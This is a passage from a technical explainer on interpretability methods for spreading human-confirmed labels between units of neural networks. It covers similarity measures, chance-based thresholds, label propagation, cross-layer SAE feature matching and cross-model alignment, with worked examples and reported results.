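where *A* and *B* are the two tensors. *M* is a fixed weighting that removes differences in arrangement with no effect on the output, and the two lengths in the denominator use the same weighting. The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

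Example:

One network calculates (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) with a single hidden neuron. Another calculates *x*₁² and *x*₂² with two neurons and subtracts the second from the first. Their weights differ, but both networks compute *x*₁² − *x*₂², so their tensor similarity is 1.

The result equals a comparison of outputs averaged over random, normally distributed inputs, but computing it doesn't require running the networks. In the black diamond experiment, the gap between the two periods was 0.24 without using any pictures, and 0.43 when the researchers compared only the output for "9". Comparing the weights directly gave 0.15.

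The method cannot be used on most current networks, because they are not multilinear. The experiments compared versions of whole networks and their outputs, so they do not show how well the measure would find matching units. A value slightly below 1 means the difference is small on average, but it can still be large on a rare kind of input.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Once software has computed the similarity of every pair of units, it needs a rule for accepting pairs. Accepting the closest match for each seed is risky, because that unit may be much more similar to another unit. A stricter rule accepts two units only if they are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning each is the other's closest match among all candidates. Dravid and colleagues used this rule to find matching neurons, which they call Rosetta Neurons.

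Example:

A person has confirmed labels for three units in one network. The table shows their correlations with units X, Y and Z in another.

| Seed | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog heads" | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| "wolves" | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| "fur" | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

"Dog heads" and X are each other's closest match, so X receives the label. The closest match for "wolves" is also X, at 0.84, but X is closer to "dog heads", so the software rejects this match. "Fur" and Z are each other's closest match, at 0.62. Y's closest match is "fur", but "fur" is closer to Z, so Y stays unlabelled.

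The rule rejects a correlation of 0.84 and accepts one of 0.62 because it uses only the order of the matches, so an accepted match may be poor. In any table without ties, the highest value belongs to a mutual pair, so the rule accepts at least one match even if the numbers are random.

Requiring two units to be each other's closest match can also be too strict. Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred dog-related units in one image network, but a single "dog" seed has only one closest match. Accepting pairs in which each unit is among the other's *k* closest matches includes more of these units, but also admits weaker matches.

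### Thresholds set against chance

The software therefore also needs a minimum similarity. One way to set it is to find out how similar the best match would be if the two networks had nothing in common:

1. Record the activations of both networks on the same inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network. Each unit keeps its activations, but they no longer belong to the same inputs as those in the other network.
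3. Note the seed's highest similarity to any candidate.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold at the value that the highest similarity exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles.

When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the activations of one network, only about 20 to 100 mutual pairs remained, regardless of the networks' size. This count also gives a rough estimate of how many matches are due to chance. If a search finds 2,000 pairs on properly aligned inputs and 60 after shuffling, about 3% of the 2,000 may be due to chance. For text, shuffling whole passages is safer than shuffling individual words, because neighbouring words are related and separating them can make chance matches look rarer than they are.

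Step 3 uses the highest similarity because a search through more candidates finds better matches by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this problem had distorted comparisons between whole networks, where researchers often report only the most similar pair of layers. Deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more pairs to choose from. After corrections for this and for the effect of wider layers, the reported trend for networks to become more alike with size largely disappeared on measures of overall structure, but agreement about which inputs lie close together remained.

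Example:

Suppose a seed and 100,000 candidates are each fully active on 5 of 10,000 inputs, chosen at random. Sharing one input with the seed gives a candidate a correlation of 0.20, and about 250 candidates will do so by chance. There is also about an 18% chance that at least one candidate will share two, which gives 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 is therefore no evidence that a candidate is like this seed, although it could be evidence for a unit that is active more often.

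A stricter comparison uses random mixtures of the neurons in each layer as a baseline. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied it in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) to five models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they subtracted its highest correlation with any mixture from its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then averaged this difference, the excess correlation, over the other four models. The excess correlation was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that no principle determines the cut-off, but a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), also used 0.5.

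Two units can match better than chance and still be too weakly related to share a label. With millions of inputs, even a correlation of 0.05 may be far above the chance level, and units that detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies, can be truly correlated. The chance level is therefore a minimum for the threshold, and people must check samples of matches to find out how much higher to set it.

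### Which labels each measure supports

If a seed label describes both inputs and effects, software should split it into two labels and test each one separately.

| Measure | Label about inputs | Label about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | Yes, for the kinds of input tested | No |
| Overlap of strongest examples | Only for strong activations | No |
| Closeness in an outside embedding | Only as a suggestion to check | No |
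| Cosine between encoder vectors | Yes, within a shared space | No |
| Cosine between decoder vectors | No | Direct effects only, within a shared space |
| Input scores for tokens | Yes, if the top tokens are coherent | No |
| Output scores for tokens | No | Direct effects only, if the top tokens are coherent |
| Change in the output | No | Yes, for the prompts tested |
| Tensor similarity | In principle, for multilinear networks | Not yet tested for single units |

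## Spreading labels inside one network

The simplest way to spread a seed label is to copy it to every unit in the network whose similarity to the seed unit is above a threshold. If the threshold is a correlation of 0.8, units whose correlation with the "dog heads" seed is 0.91 or 0.85 receive the label, and a unit at 0.79 does not.

A label copied in this way is easy to trace because it comes directly from one seed. However, the rule labels few units when seeds are scarce, and it doesn't specify which label to use when a unit is above the threshold for two seeds with different labels.

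Software could label more units by copying the label again, from each newly labelled unit to the units that resemble it. After several of these hops, the label can reach units that are unlike its seed. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. The angles can add up, so the correlation with the seed may fall to 0.62 after two hops of 0.9 and to 0.22 after three. After four hops it can be negative, even though every hop passed the threshold.

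### Label propagation

Label propagation takes all the seeds and all the paths between units into account. Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced it in 2002, in *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Label Propagation*, for classifying data when only a few examples have labels. In the version that they analysed with John Lafferty a year later, it works as follows on a similarity graph:

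1. Each seed has a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for every other label. These scores stay fixed.
2. Every other unit starts with a score of 0 for each label.
3. Software replaces each of these units' scores with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.
4. It repeats step 3 until the scores stop changing.

If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between units *i* and *j*, the average in step 3 is

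*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

The final scores minimise Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)², summed over all edges, while the seeds' scores stay fixed. A difference between two units' scores therefore adds more to the sum when the units are more similar. As long as every unit has a path to some seed, the starting scores of the non-seed units do not affect the result.

Example:

Five units form a chain. A is a seed for "dog" and E is a seed for "car". The edge weights are 0.9 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, 0.6 between C and D, and 0.9 between D and E. The "dog" scores change as follows:

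| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Final | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

B's final "dog" score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.8. The "car" scores for B, C and D are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. B therefore receives the label "dog" and D receives "car", while C is undecided.

The scores are also probabilities. A random walk that starts at B and repeatedly moves to a neighbouring unit, following edges with chances proportional to their weights, has a 0.8 probability of reaching A before E.

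The graph should contain only strong edges. A network of 100,000 units has about 5 billion pairs, and most of their similarities are close to the chance level. Together, these weak edges can outweigh the strong ones, because 10,000 edges with a weight of 0.01 add up to 100, compared with 0.9 for a single strong edge. Software therefore usually keeps only each unit's few closest neighbours.

### Seeds that can be revised

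Holding the seeds fixed assumes that people never confirm a wrong label. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2003). For each label, their method chooses scores that minimise

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*f*ᵢ/√*d*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ/√*d*ⱼ)² + μ Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The first sum covers all edges and the second all units. *d*ᵢ is the total weight of unit *i*'s edges, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if unit *i* is a seed for the label and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises changes to the seeds but no longer forbids them. The solution has a closed form:

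*f* = (1 − α)(*I* − α*S*)⁻¹*y*, with α = 1/(1 + μ)

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *S* is the matrix with entries *w*ᵢⱼ/√(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ). When α is close to 0, the seeds keep almost exactly the labels people gave them, and neighbours have more influence as α approaches 1.

Example:

Three units are equally similar to one another. People have confirmed "dog" for the first and "car" for the other two. With α at 0.5, the first unit scores 0.60 for "dog" and 0.40 for "car", so it keeps its label. With α at 0.9, it scores 0.38 for "dog" and 0.62 for "car". Its label changes to "car" when α passes two thirds.

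When a person's label for a seed unit conflicts with its neighbours' labels, the graph can't show which is right. The person may have mislabelled a car unit, or the similarity measure may be missing a real difference between the seed and its neighbours. Sending the seed back to a person is better than letting software overwrite a confirmed label.

### When to leave a unit unlabelled

Unit C's scores for "dog" and "car" are equal, which is one reason to abstain from labeling it. A rule can require a minimum gap between the two highest label scores.

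Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, calculate how much closer a feature's best match must be than the second best for the match to be certain. If every measured distance is wrong by at most ε, the best match is sure to be the true closest one when this gap is more than 2ε, because its distance could be too low by ε and the second best's too high by ε. They recommend leaving features with small gaps ungrouped or marking them as uncertain. For labels, the gap should be measured between the best candidates with different labels, since two nearly tied "dog" units would give the same label.

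A rule for abstaining must check absolute similarity as well as the gap between scores. Suppose the chain has a sixth unit, F, whose only edge is to B, with a weight of 0.05. The weighted average for F is 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.05, so F also scores 0.8 for "dog". Its lead over "car" is as wide as B's, although F barely resembles anything in the graph. The weight cancels out because the scores only measure similarity to one seed relative to the others.

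One solution is to add an artificial seed for "no label" and connect every unlabelled unit to it with the same weight. A unit whose other edges are weak then gets most of its score from this seed.

Example:

With a weight of 0.2 for the edges to the "no label" seed, the final scores are:

| Unit | "dog" | "car" | no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
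| F | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

If a label needs a score above 0.5, B receives "dog", D receives "car", and both C and F stay unlabelled.

The weight of the edges to "no label" works like a similarity threshold. If a unit's only other edge leads to a seed, the unit scores above 0.5 exactly when that edge is stronger than its edge to "no label". People can raise the weight if too many spread labels are wrong.

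### Units with more than one label

In ordinary label propagation, a unit's scores for all labels add up to 1, so one score can rise only if another falls. This makes sense when each item belongs to a single class, such as a handwritten digit, but it works poorly for polysemantic units, which can have several correct labels at once.

Suppose unit G responds to both cats and cars, and has edges of weight 0.7 to a "cat" seed and a "car" seed. It scores 0.5 for each label, just as C did for "dog" and "car", even though G should get both labels and C may need none.

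The remedy is to score each label separately, as a yes-or-no question. For "cat", a seed counts as 1 if people have confirmed that it responds to cats, and as 0 if they have tested it and found that it doesn't. A "car" seed that nobody has tested on cats is left out, because scoring it 0 would give the same result as before. The "no label" seed also becomes essential, because without any seed at 0, every unit with a path to the "cat" seed would score 1.

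With a weight of 0.2 for "no label", G now scores 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for "cat" and the same for "car", so it gets both labels. C scores only 0.42 for each of its candidates and stays unlabelled.

Polysemantic units can also pass labels to the wrong neighbours. Suppose unit H responds only to cats, and its one strong edge leads to G with a weight of 0.7. H then scores 0.52 for "car", enough to receive a false label. Letting units with several labels receive scores but not pass them on can prevent this. Another option is to spread labels between SAE features instead of neurons, since fewer features should be polysemantic.

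### From one layer to the next

A network often carries the same information through many layers, so a label confirmed in one layer may also fit units in the next. In most language models, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. The directions of SAE features from different layers all refer to this list, so researchers can compare them.

The four studies below examine such matches. None of them starts from human-confirmed labels or uses label propagation, but they show how often neighbouring layers contain features that deserve the same label.

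Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, present SAE Match, which pairs all the features of one layer with those of another. If *d*ᵢ is the decoder vector of feature *i* in the first layer and *d*′ⱼ that of feature *j* in the second, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ − *d*′_π(i)‖²

The researchers also included the encoder vectors, but decoder vectors alone worked about as well. Encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

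Before matching, the method adjusts the vectors for scale. The numbers in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, and so do the thresholds above which SAE features become active. The method divides each encoder vector by its feature's threshold and multiplies the decoder vector by the same threshold. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but the length of the decoder vector now reflects the typical size of the feature's contribution.

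Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o had described the features, and a smaller model judged whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Adjusting for scale improved the verdicts, but almost no pairs in the first layers were judged "same", and the number rose only after layer 10.

The SAEs may be part of the cause. In the first five layers, the average number of features active at once ranged from 59 to 141, compared with 68 to 83 in nearly all later layers. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar averages, matched features reconstructed the next layer's activations better, but they did not report whether the descriptions also agreed better. They also suggest that early features may be more polysemantic, which would make short descriptions a poor basis for comparison.

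One-to-one matching can pass a label to an unrelated feature. Suppose a "dog" feature and a "wolf" feature in one layer merge into a single "canine" feature in the next. Only one of them can be matched to "canine", so the other must be matched to a leftover feature, however different. One-to-one matching therefore also needs a minimum similarity, with a separate cut-off for each pair of layers because typical distances vary between pairs.

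### Features that appear for the first time

Some features have no counterpart in the previous layer because their own layer creates them. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) look for each feature's origin in three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the output of the attention mechanism, and the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately). In each place, they find the feature whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to the target feature's. Several features can share the same match, so the method allows for mergers.

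The similarities suggest what happened to the feature, and therefore what to do with a label:

| Similar feature in the previous layer | Similar feature in the attention or MLP output | Likely history | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over | Copy it |
| Yes | Yes | Carried over and processed | Copy it, but check more of these |
| No | Yes | New in this layer | Confirm a new seed |
| No | No | Unknown | Abstain |

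The classification of histories comes from the paper, which sets the boundary between high and low similarity separately for each layer. The advice on labels follows from this classification but has not been tested.

To check the classification, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on general text, children's stories, mathematics and program code. For each active feature, they recorded which of its three matches were active on the same token. Features whose MLP match was active, for example, tended to have a higher cosine similarity to that match. This supports using decoder vectors to spread labels that describe a feature's inputs between these layers, even though these vectors directly represent only what the feature adds.

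In the first five or so layers, many features had no active match. From about layer 16 on, a growing share of features came only from the previous layer's residual stream. Labels should therefore spread more easily between late layers, which agrees with the results of SAE Match.

The researchers also removed a feature's match from the activations and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched it off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When several matches were active together, removing one had less effect. Such a feature probably has several sources, and a label copied from one of them may describe only part of it.

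### Comparing what activates the features

Instead of decoder vectors, Cao and colleagues compare the activating inputs themselves, in four steps:

1. For each feature, they collect the 500 tokens that activate it most, and weight each token by the strength of the activation.
2. They look up the activations of one chosen layer at all these tokens. Features from different layers are now sets of points in the same space.
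3. They keep the 25 candidates whose average points are closest to that of the target.
4. Among these, they choose the candidate with the smallest optimal-transport distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other.

Example:

If the points lie on a line, one feature might be active equally at 0 and 10, perhaps on cats and cars, and another only at 5. Both have an average of 5, so comparing averages cannot tell them apart. Turning the first into the second means moving half the weight from 0 to 5 and the other half from 10 to 5, so the optimal-transport distance is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.

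For each pair of layers, the researchers matched 100 features. A language model described the features, then judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The table shows the percentage of matches it accepted. "Cosine" is the method of Laptev and colleagues, and "scaled distance" follows SAE Match.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Cosine, direct | Cosine, layer by layer | Scaled distance, direct | Scaled distance, layer by layer |
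|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | – | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | – | 17.2 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

Optimal transport did much better in Gemma, but only slightly better in GPT-2. The kind of SAE may explain the difference. The GPT-2 features came from the residual stream, which carries information forward, while the Gemma features came from MLP outputs, which contain only what each MLP adds. Two MLPs may respond to the same topic but add different directions, in which case comparing decoder vectors would miss the match.

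Most of the improvement seems to come from looking up the activations in a shared layer. When Cao and colleagues replaced each set of points with its average, accuracy fell only from 58.6% to 55.2% between Gemma's layers 12 and 13. Between layers 12 and 25, it rose from 33.6% to 39.6%. The method doesn't need many examples. In a separate test on layers 12 and 13, accuracy was 61.0% with 16 tokens per feature, about as good as with 500, and 37.6% with one.

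In one experiment, the researchers gave Gemma all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and drew each feature's activations as a grid. A feature that responds when the first number is 5, for instance, lights up a single row. Ten volunteers compared the grids of matched features without knowing which method had produced each match, and preferred those from optimal transport by a wide margin. All the features came from one layer, so this result does not show how well the method works across layers.

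### Across many layers

To carry a label from layer 5 to layer 11, software can compare the two layers directly or follow matches through the layers between them. Laptev and colleagues chose to follow matches because features change so much across many layers that direct matching becomes difficult. In the GPT-2 results above, however, direct matching was two to three times as accurate in nearly every comparison. The Gemma results were mixed.

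Balagansky and colleagues also found that direct matches worked better than chains of matches, which worked well only over short distances. The similarity between matched descriptions declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

The chains in these experiments always continued to the last layer, however poor the next match was. Chains are useful for spreading labels because software can stop at a weak match. It can also compare each new unit directly with the original seed and withdraw the label if the two are no longer alike.

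Another approach is to train the features so that they are easier to follow. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) replace ordinary SAEs with sparse networks that each predict the next layer's activations. At first, each sparse network may use 64 features at a time. Then, working backwards from the last layer, training lowers this limit to 32 and rewards each network for predicting which features will be active in the next layer, and how strongly.

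The link between two features in neighbouring layers is the product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later one's encoder vector. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest links made up 54.5% of its total link strength, compared with 23.1% for ordinary SAEs. The researchers caution that they trained partly for this concentration. As a control, they trained a direct map from one layer's features to the next layer's. Its links were even more concentrated, but it predicted the next layer's features poorly.

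A better test for label spreading paired each of 50 features from layer 17 with the feature it was most strongly linked to. One language model described the features, and another judged whether the two descriptions in each pair expressed the same concept. It judged 72% of the pairs to match, compared with 48% for an existing type of SAE trained to preserve the network's output, and 2% for random pairs. Kaneko and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and report no blinded study with people.

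Even if each hop independently had a 72% chance of keeping the concept, only about 27% of labels would still be right after four hops. Following only the strongest links should do better, but the paper does not report how the verdicts depend on link strength. The method also requires new features, so people would have to confirm their seeds again. Training took about one and a half times as long as for ordinary SAEs.

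The chains in GPT-2 Large show why one copying rule does not suit every hop. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, so its label could probably be copied at each hop. A feature for speech split into one for what someone says and one for who says it. The label "speech" would be too broad for either, so each needs a new label. Several features for who is speaking merged into one, which should receive a label only if that label fits all of them. A feature for local grammar gradually lost its successor, as the share of its strongest link fell from 17% to 7%, so its label should not be copied further.

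## Carrying labels to another network

Software can compare the layers of one language model because they all read from the same residual stream. Two separately trained networks share no such stream. Neuron 500 in one is no more likely to resemble neuron 500 in the other than to resemble any other neuron there, so software must first find out which parts correspond.

The reference network is the one whose units already have labels, and the subject network is the one that receives them. Software can look for a single unit in the subject network that behaves like a labelled unit, or it can work out how the whole activation space of one network maps onto that of the other. Researchers have tested both approaches, but none of the studies below starts from labels that people had confirmed.

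### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for neurons that respond alike in eight image networks. Five of the networks analyse pictures and three generate them. Some had learned from category names, some from captions and some from pictures alone. The search had five steps:

1. A generating network produces 1,600 pictures. Software records where in each picture every one of its units is active.
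2. An analysing network receives the same pictures, and software records the same for its units.
3. Software correlates every unit of the first network with every unit of the second, over all pictures and all positions. It keeps a pair if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
4. It repeats this for the other analysing networks, and keeps the generator's units that have a match in every one of them.
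5. It groups units of the generator that also match each other, since several may respond to the same thing.

This typically left around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, a person's head, hands and shirt, outlines, shading, and skin tone. The researchers identified each concept by looking at examples and did not test the names on new pictures.

They also used the generator to find out what a matched pair of units responds to. Software adjusted the generator's input until the generator's unit was active in the same places as its partner in the analysing network, and repeated this from several random starting points. For one pair, the resulting pictures had the colour red in common, although the original examples could have suggested "hat". A person confirming a seed label could use such pictures as near misses.

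This method compares each network's units with the generator's units. A unit in network A and a unit in network B can therefore match the same generator unit without ever having been compared directly. Copying a label from one to the other relies on two separate matches, so it is safer to calculate the direct correlation between the two units first.

### Matches in larger networks

Three years later, Dravid and colleagues studied how the number of such matches changes as networks grow. They compared language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), pairing models of about the same size. The models ranged from roughly 100 million parameters and 40,000 neurons to about 30 billion parameters and 2 million neurons. They ran each pair on the same 10 million tokens from the Pile. For images, they paired networks that analyse images with networks that generate them, using 50,000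 generated images and networks with up to 5 billion parameters.

They counted mutual nearest neighbours, without requiring a minimum correlation. The counts closely followed a power law:

number of matches = *c* · *x*^α

Here *x* is the average number of neurons in the two networks and *c* depends on the families compared. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both text and images. Because α is below 1, larger networks have more matches, but a smaller share of their neurons is matched. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in neurons.

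| Exponent | Number of matches | Share of neurons with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of the former share |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% of the former share |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% of the former share |

Example:

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 neurons in a small network, or 10%, have a match. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with a million neurons has about 40,000 matches, or 4%. A person can therefore carry about four times as many labels between the larger networks, but the other neurons, about 960,000, need another method.

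More candidates also mean more chance matches, so the search itself could have produced the growth. Two controls gave evidence against this. In untrained networks with random weights, the search found very few matches, and their number did not rise steadily with size. When the researchers shuffled a trained network's activations, the remaining chance matches showed no such trend either. The exponents also stayed in a similar range when the researchers accepted pairs in which each neuron was among the other's several closest matches. The same pattern appeared when they required a neuron to have matches in two other families instead of one.

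The one exception was DINOv3, an image network whose matches did not grow steadily, although those of its predecessor, DINOv2, did. DINOv3's training includes an extra rule that keeps the relations inside its intermediate layers close to what they were earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this rule changes what single neurons represent. A new network may therefore have fewer usable matches than its predecessor in the same family.

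### Why some neurons match and others do not

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a simple model. A network has more features than neurons, so not every feature can have its own neuron. The importance of the feature ranked *r* falls as *r*^−β, with β above 1. Making a mixed feature cleaner has diminishing returns, and the total amount of cleanness available to share among the features grows in proportion to the number of neurons *N*. The best solution gives the most important features a neuron each and leaves the rest mixed. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as *N*^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

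The model can fit any exponent below 1 with a suitable β, so the fit alone is weak evidence for it. A better test is its prediction that matched neurons become cleaner as networks grow, while the others become more mixed. GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron had a single theme. The share of neurons it judged to have a single theme rose with network size among matched neurons and fell among the others. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new pictures would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

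The model also gives a useful reading of the correlation between two neurons. Suppose a feature accounts for a share *p* of the variation in one neuron's activation and a share *p*′ in the other's, and the rest of each is unrelated. Then

correlation = √(*pp*′)

Example:

Two neurons can have a correlation of 0.6 if "dog heads" accounts for 60% of the variation in both, or if it accounts for 90% in one and 40% in the other, since √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In the second case, a person who studies the first neuron will find that the label fits very well, and software will then copy it to the second neuron, which varies mostly for other reasons.

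A reviewer should therefore look at the receiving neuron, even if the label fits the original neuron very well. The formula is only a guide, because the unrelated parts of two real neurons may overlap.

One experiment tested a matched neuron on code whose programming language was known. A language model had read the passages that most activated two neurons of Pythia 6.9B and described both neurons as responding to JavaScript. Only one had a match in OPT. For each neuron, the researchers ranked functions in six programming languages by average activation and selected from the top until they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript, about 6% of the total. Because the amounts were equal, label precision and label recall were almost the same, at about 0.98 for the matched neuron and 0.09 for the unmatched one, compared with 0.06 for a random choice.

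The difference is striking, but it comes from only one neuron of each kind. The researchers also ran the test only on the neuron in Pythia, so we don't know whether its partner in OPT would have scored equally well, which is what matters for label spreading.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and only 1% to 5% of neurons passed the cut-off for excess correlation and counted as universal. Networks from different families also differ in data, architecture and training, so one might expect far fewer matches between them.

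We cannot compare this share directly with the counts of Rosetta Neurons, because mutual nearest neighbours can be only weakly correlated. Still, it suggests that the strictest one-to-one matching will leave most neurons without a label even under the best conditions.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, and most belonged to a few families. Some had similar roles in the network, either switching off attention heads, making the next-token prediction more or less certain, or raising or lowering the scores of a particular set of tokens. The neurons easiest to match are therefore among the easiest to label, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about the rest.

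A neuron can also have a counterpart in one network but not in another. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* allows for this by comparing one reference model with each of four others separately, which gives four sets of universal neurons instead of a single average. Carrying labels to a particular network requires the set for that network.

### SAEs that disagree about the same network

Separately trained SAEs add differences of their own, although SAE features would otherwise seem a better choice than neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same network and data, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs.

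The disagreement appeared across several layers, three language models, two datasets and several kinds of SAE. SAEs with the penalty λ‖*z*‖₁ were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero. The difference remained when both types used equally few features at a time.

If the label "legal contracts" has high precision and recall for a feature, it describes that feature whether or not another SAE would have found it. But when someone retrains the SAE, an unshared feature has no match in the new one, so its label can't be carried over. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way of dividing up the activations, and that its features are not a complete list of what the network uses.

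Low agreement between the SAEs of two networks is therefore hard to interpret. If only 20% of their features match, but two SAEs trained on the reference network match on only 30%, much of the mismatch may come from the SAEs rather than from differences between the networks. Training a second SAE on the reference network provides this baseline and shows which features appear in both SAEs. Those features are good candidates for seed labels to carry to other networks.

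### Rotating one space onto another

One-to-one matching fails when the subject network spreads the same information over several units. The label then belongs to a direction in that network's activation space, and software can find the direction by mapping one network's activation space onto the other's.

Let *A*_c hold the reference network's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let *A*_s hold the subject network's activations on the same inputs. Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the table *T* that minimises

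‖*A*_s − *A*_c *T*ᵀ‖² subject to *TT*ᵀ = *I*

The condition allows the method to rotate or mirror the space but not stretch it, so lengths and angles stay the same. If both spaces have the same number of dimensions, there is a direct solution, *T* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *A*_sᵀ*A*_c.

Example:

In the reference network, a photograph of a dog gives the activations (1, 0) and a photograph of a car gives (0, 1). In the subject network, the same photographs give (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each subject neuron has a nonzero activation for both photographs, so neither fits either label. Orthogonal Procrustes finds a rotation that maps "dog" to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second. This direction has the value 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the dog and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the car, so it is a unit that fits the label.

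### Atlas-Alignment

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used this method to carry labels between language models. Their reference units were the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 in one version and 65,000 in another. The subject networks included GPT-2, three Qwen models, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers ran a million short passages, mostly single sentences, through the networks. They used half to find the mapping and half to test it. For each unit, they kept only its highest activation in each passage, which avoids mismatches in how the models divide text. This also discards the activation's position, so a unit active only on the last comma of a list could look the same as one active on the whole list.

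The paper's introduction describes the reference units as human-labelled, but their labels came from automated methods. The main tests do not depend on them.

In the first test, the researchers chose 100 of the smaller SAE's features at random and mapped each one to a direction in the subject network. They ranked the test passages by how well each fitted this direction, and used average precision to measure how high the passages that activated the original feature ranked. Average precision takes the share of passages so far that activate the feature, at each activating passage in the ranking, and averages these shares. If the only activating passages are ranked first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

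Orthogonal Procrustes reached an average precision of 0.36 to 0.49, depending on the network and layer, compared with 0.046 for a random order. The mapping therefore carries information about the features. But an average precision below 0.5 also means that many passages near the top of the ranking do not activate the original feature. Any errors in the original label add to these.

The second test went in the opposite direction, from neurons in one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama model:

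1. A language model wrote 20 passages for each neuron, based on an existing machine-written description.
2. The researchers averaged the reference features' activations on these passages.
3. They mapped this average into Llama's layer and ranked the neurons by how well they fitted it.
4. They took 1 divided by the rank of the correct neuron, so that first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. The average over all neurons is the mean reciprocal rank.

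The table compares orthogonal Procrustes with four other mappings on this layer, using the smaller SAE. "Correlation" represents each neuron by its correlations with all the reference features. The simplified version of SemanticLens represents each neuron by the average reference activations on the examples that activate it most strongly.

| Mapping | Average precision | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
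| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| SemanticLens, simplified | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Covariance | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Chance | 0.046 | 0.015 |

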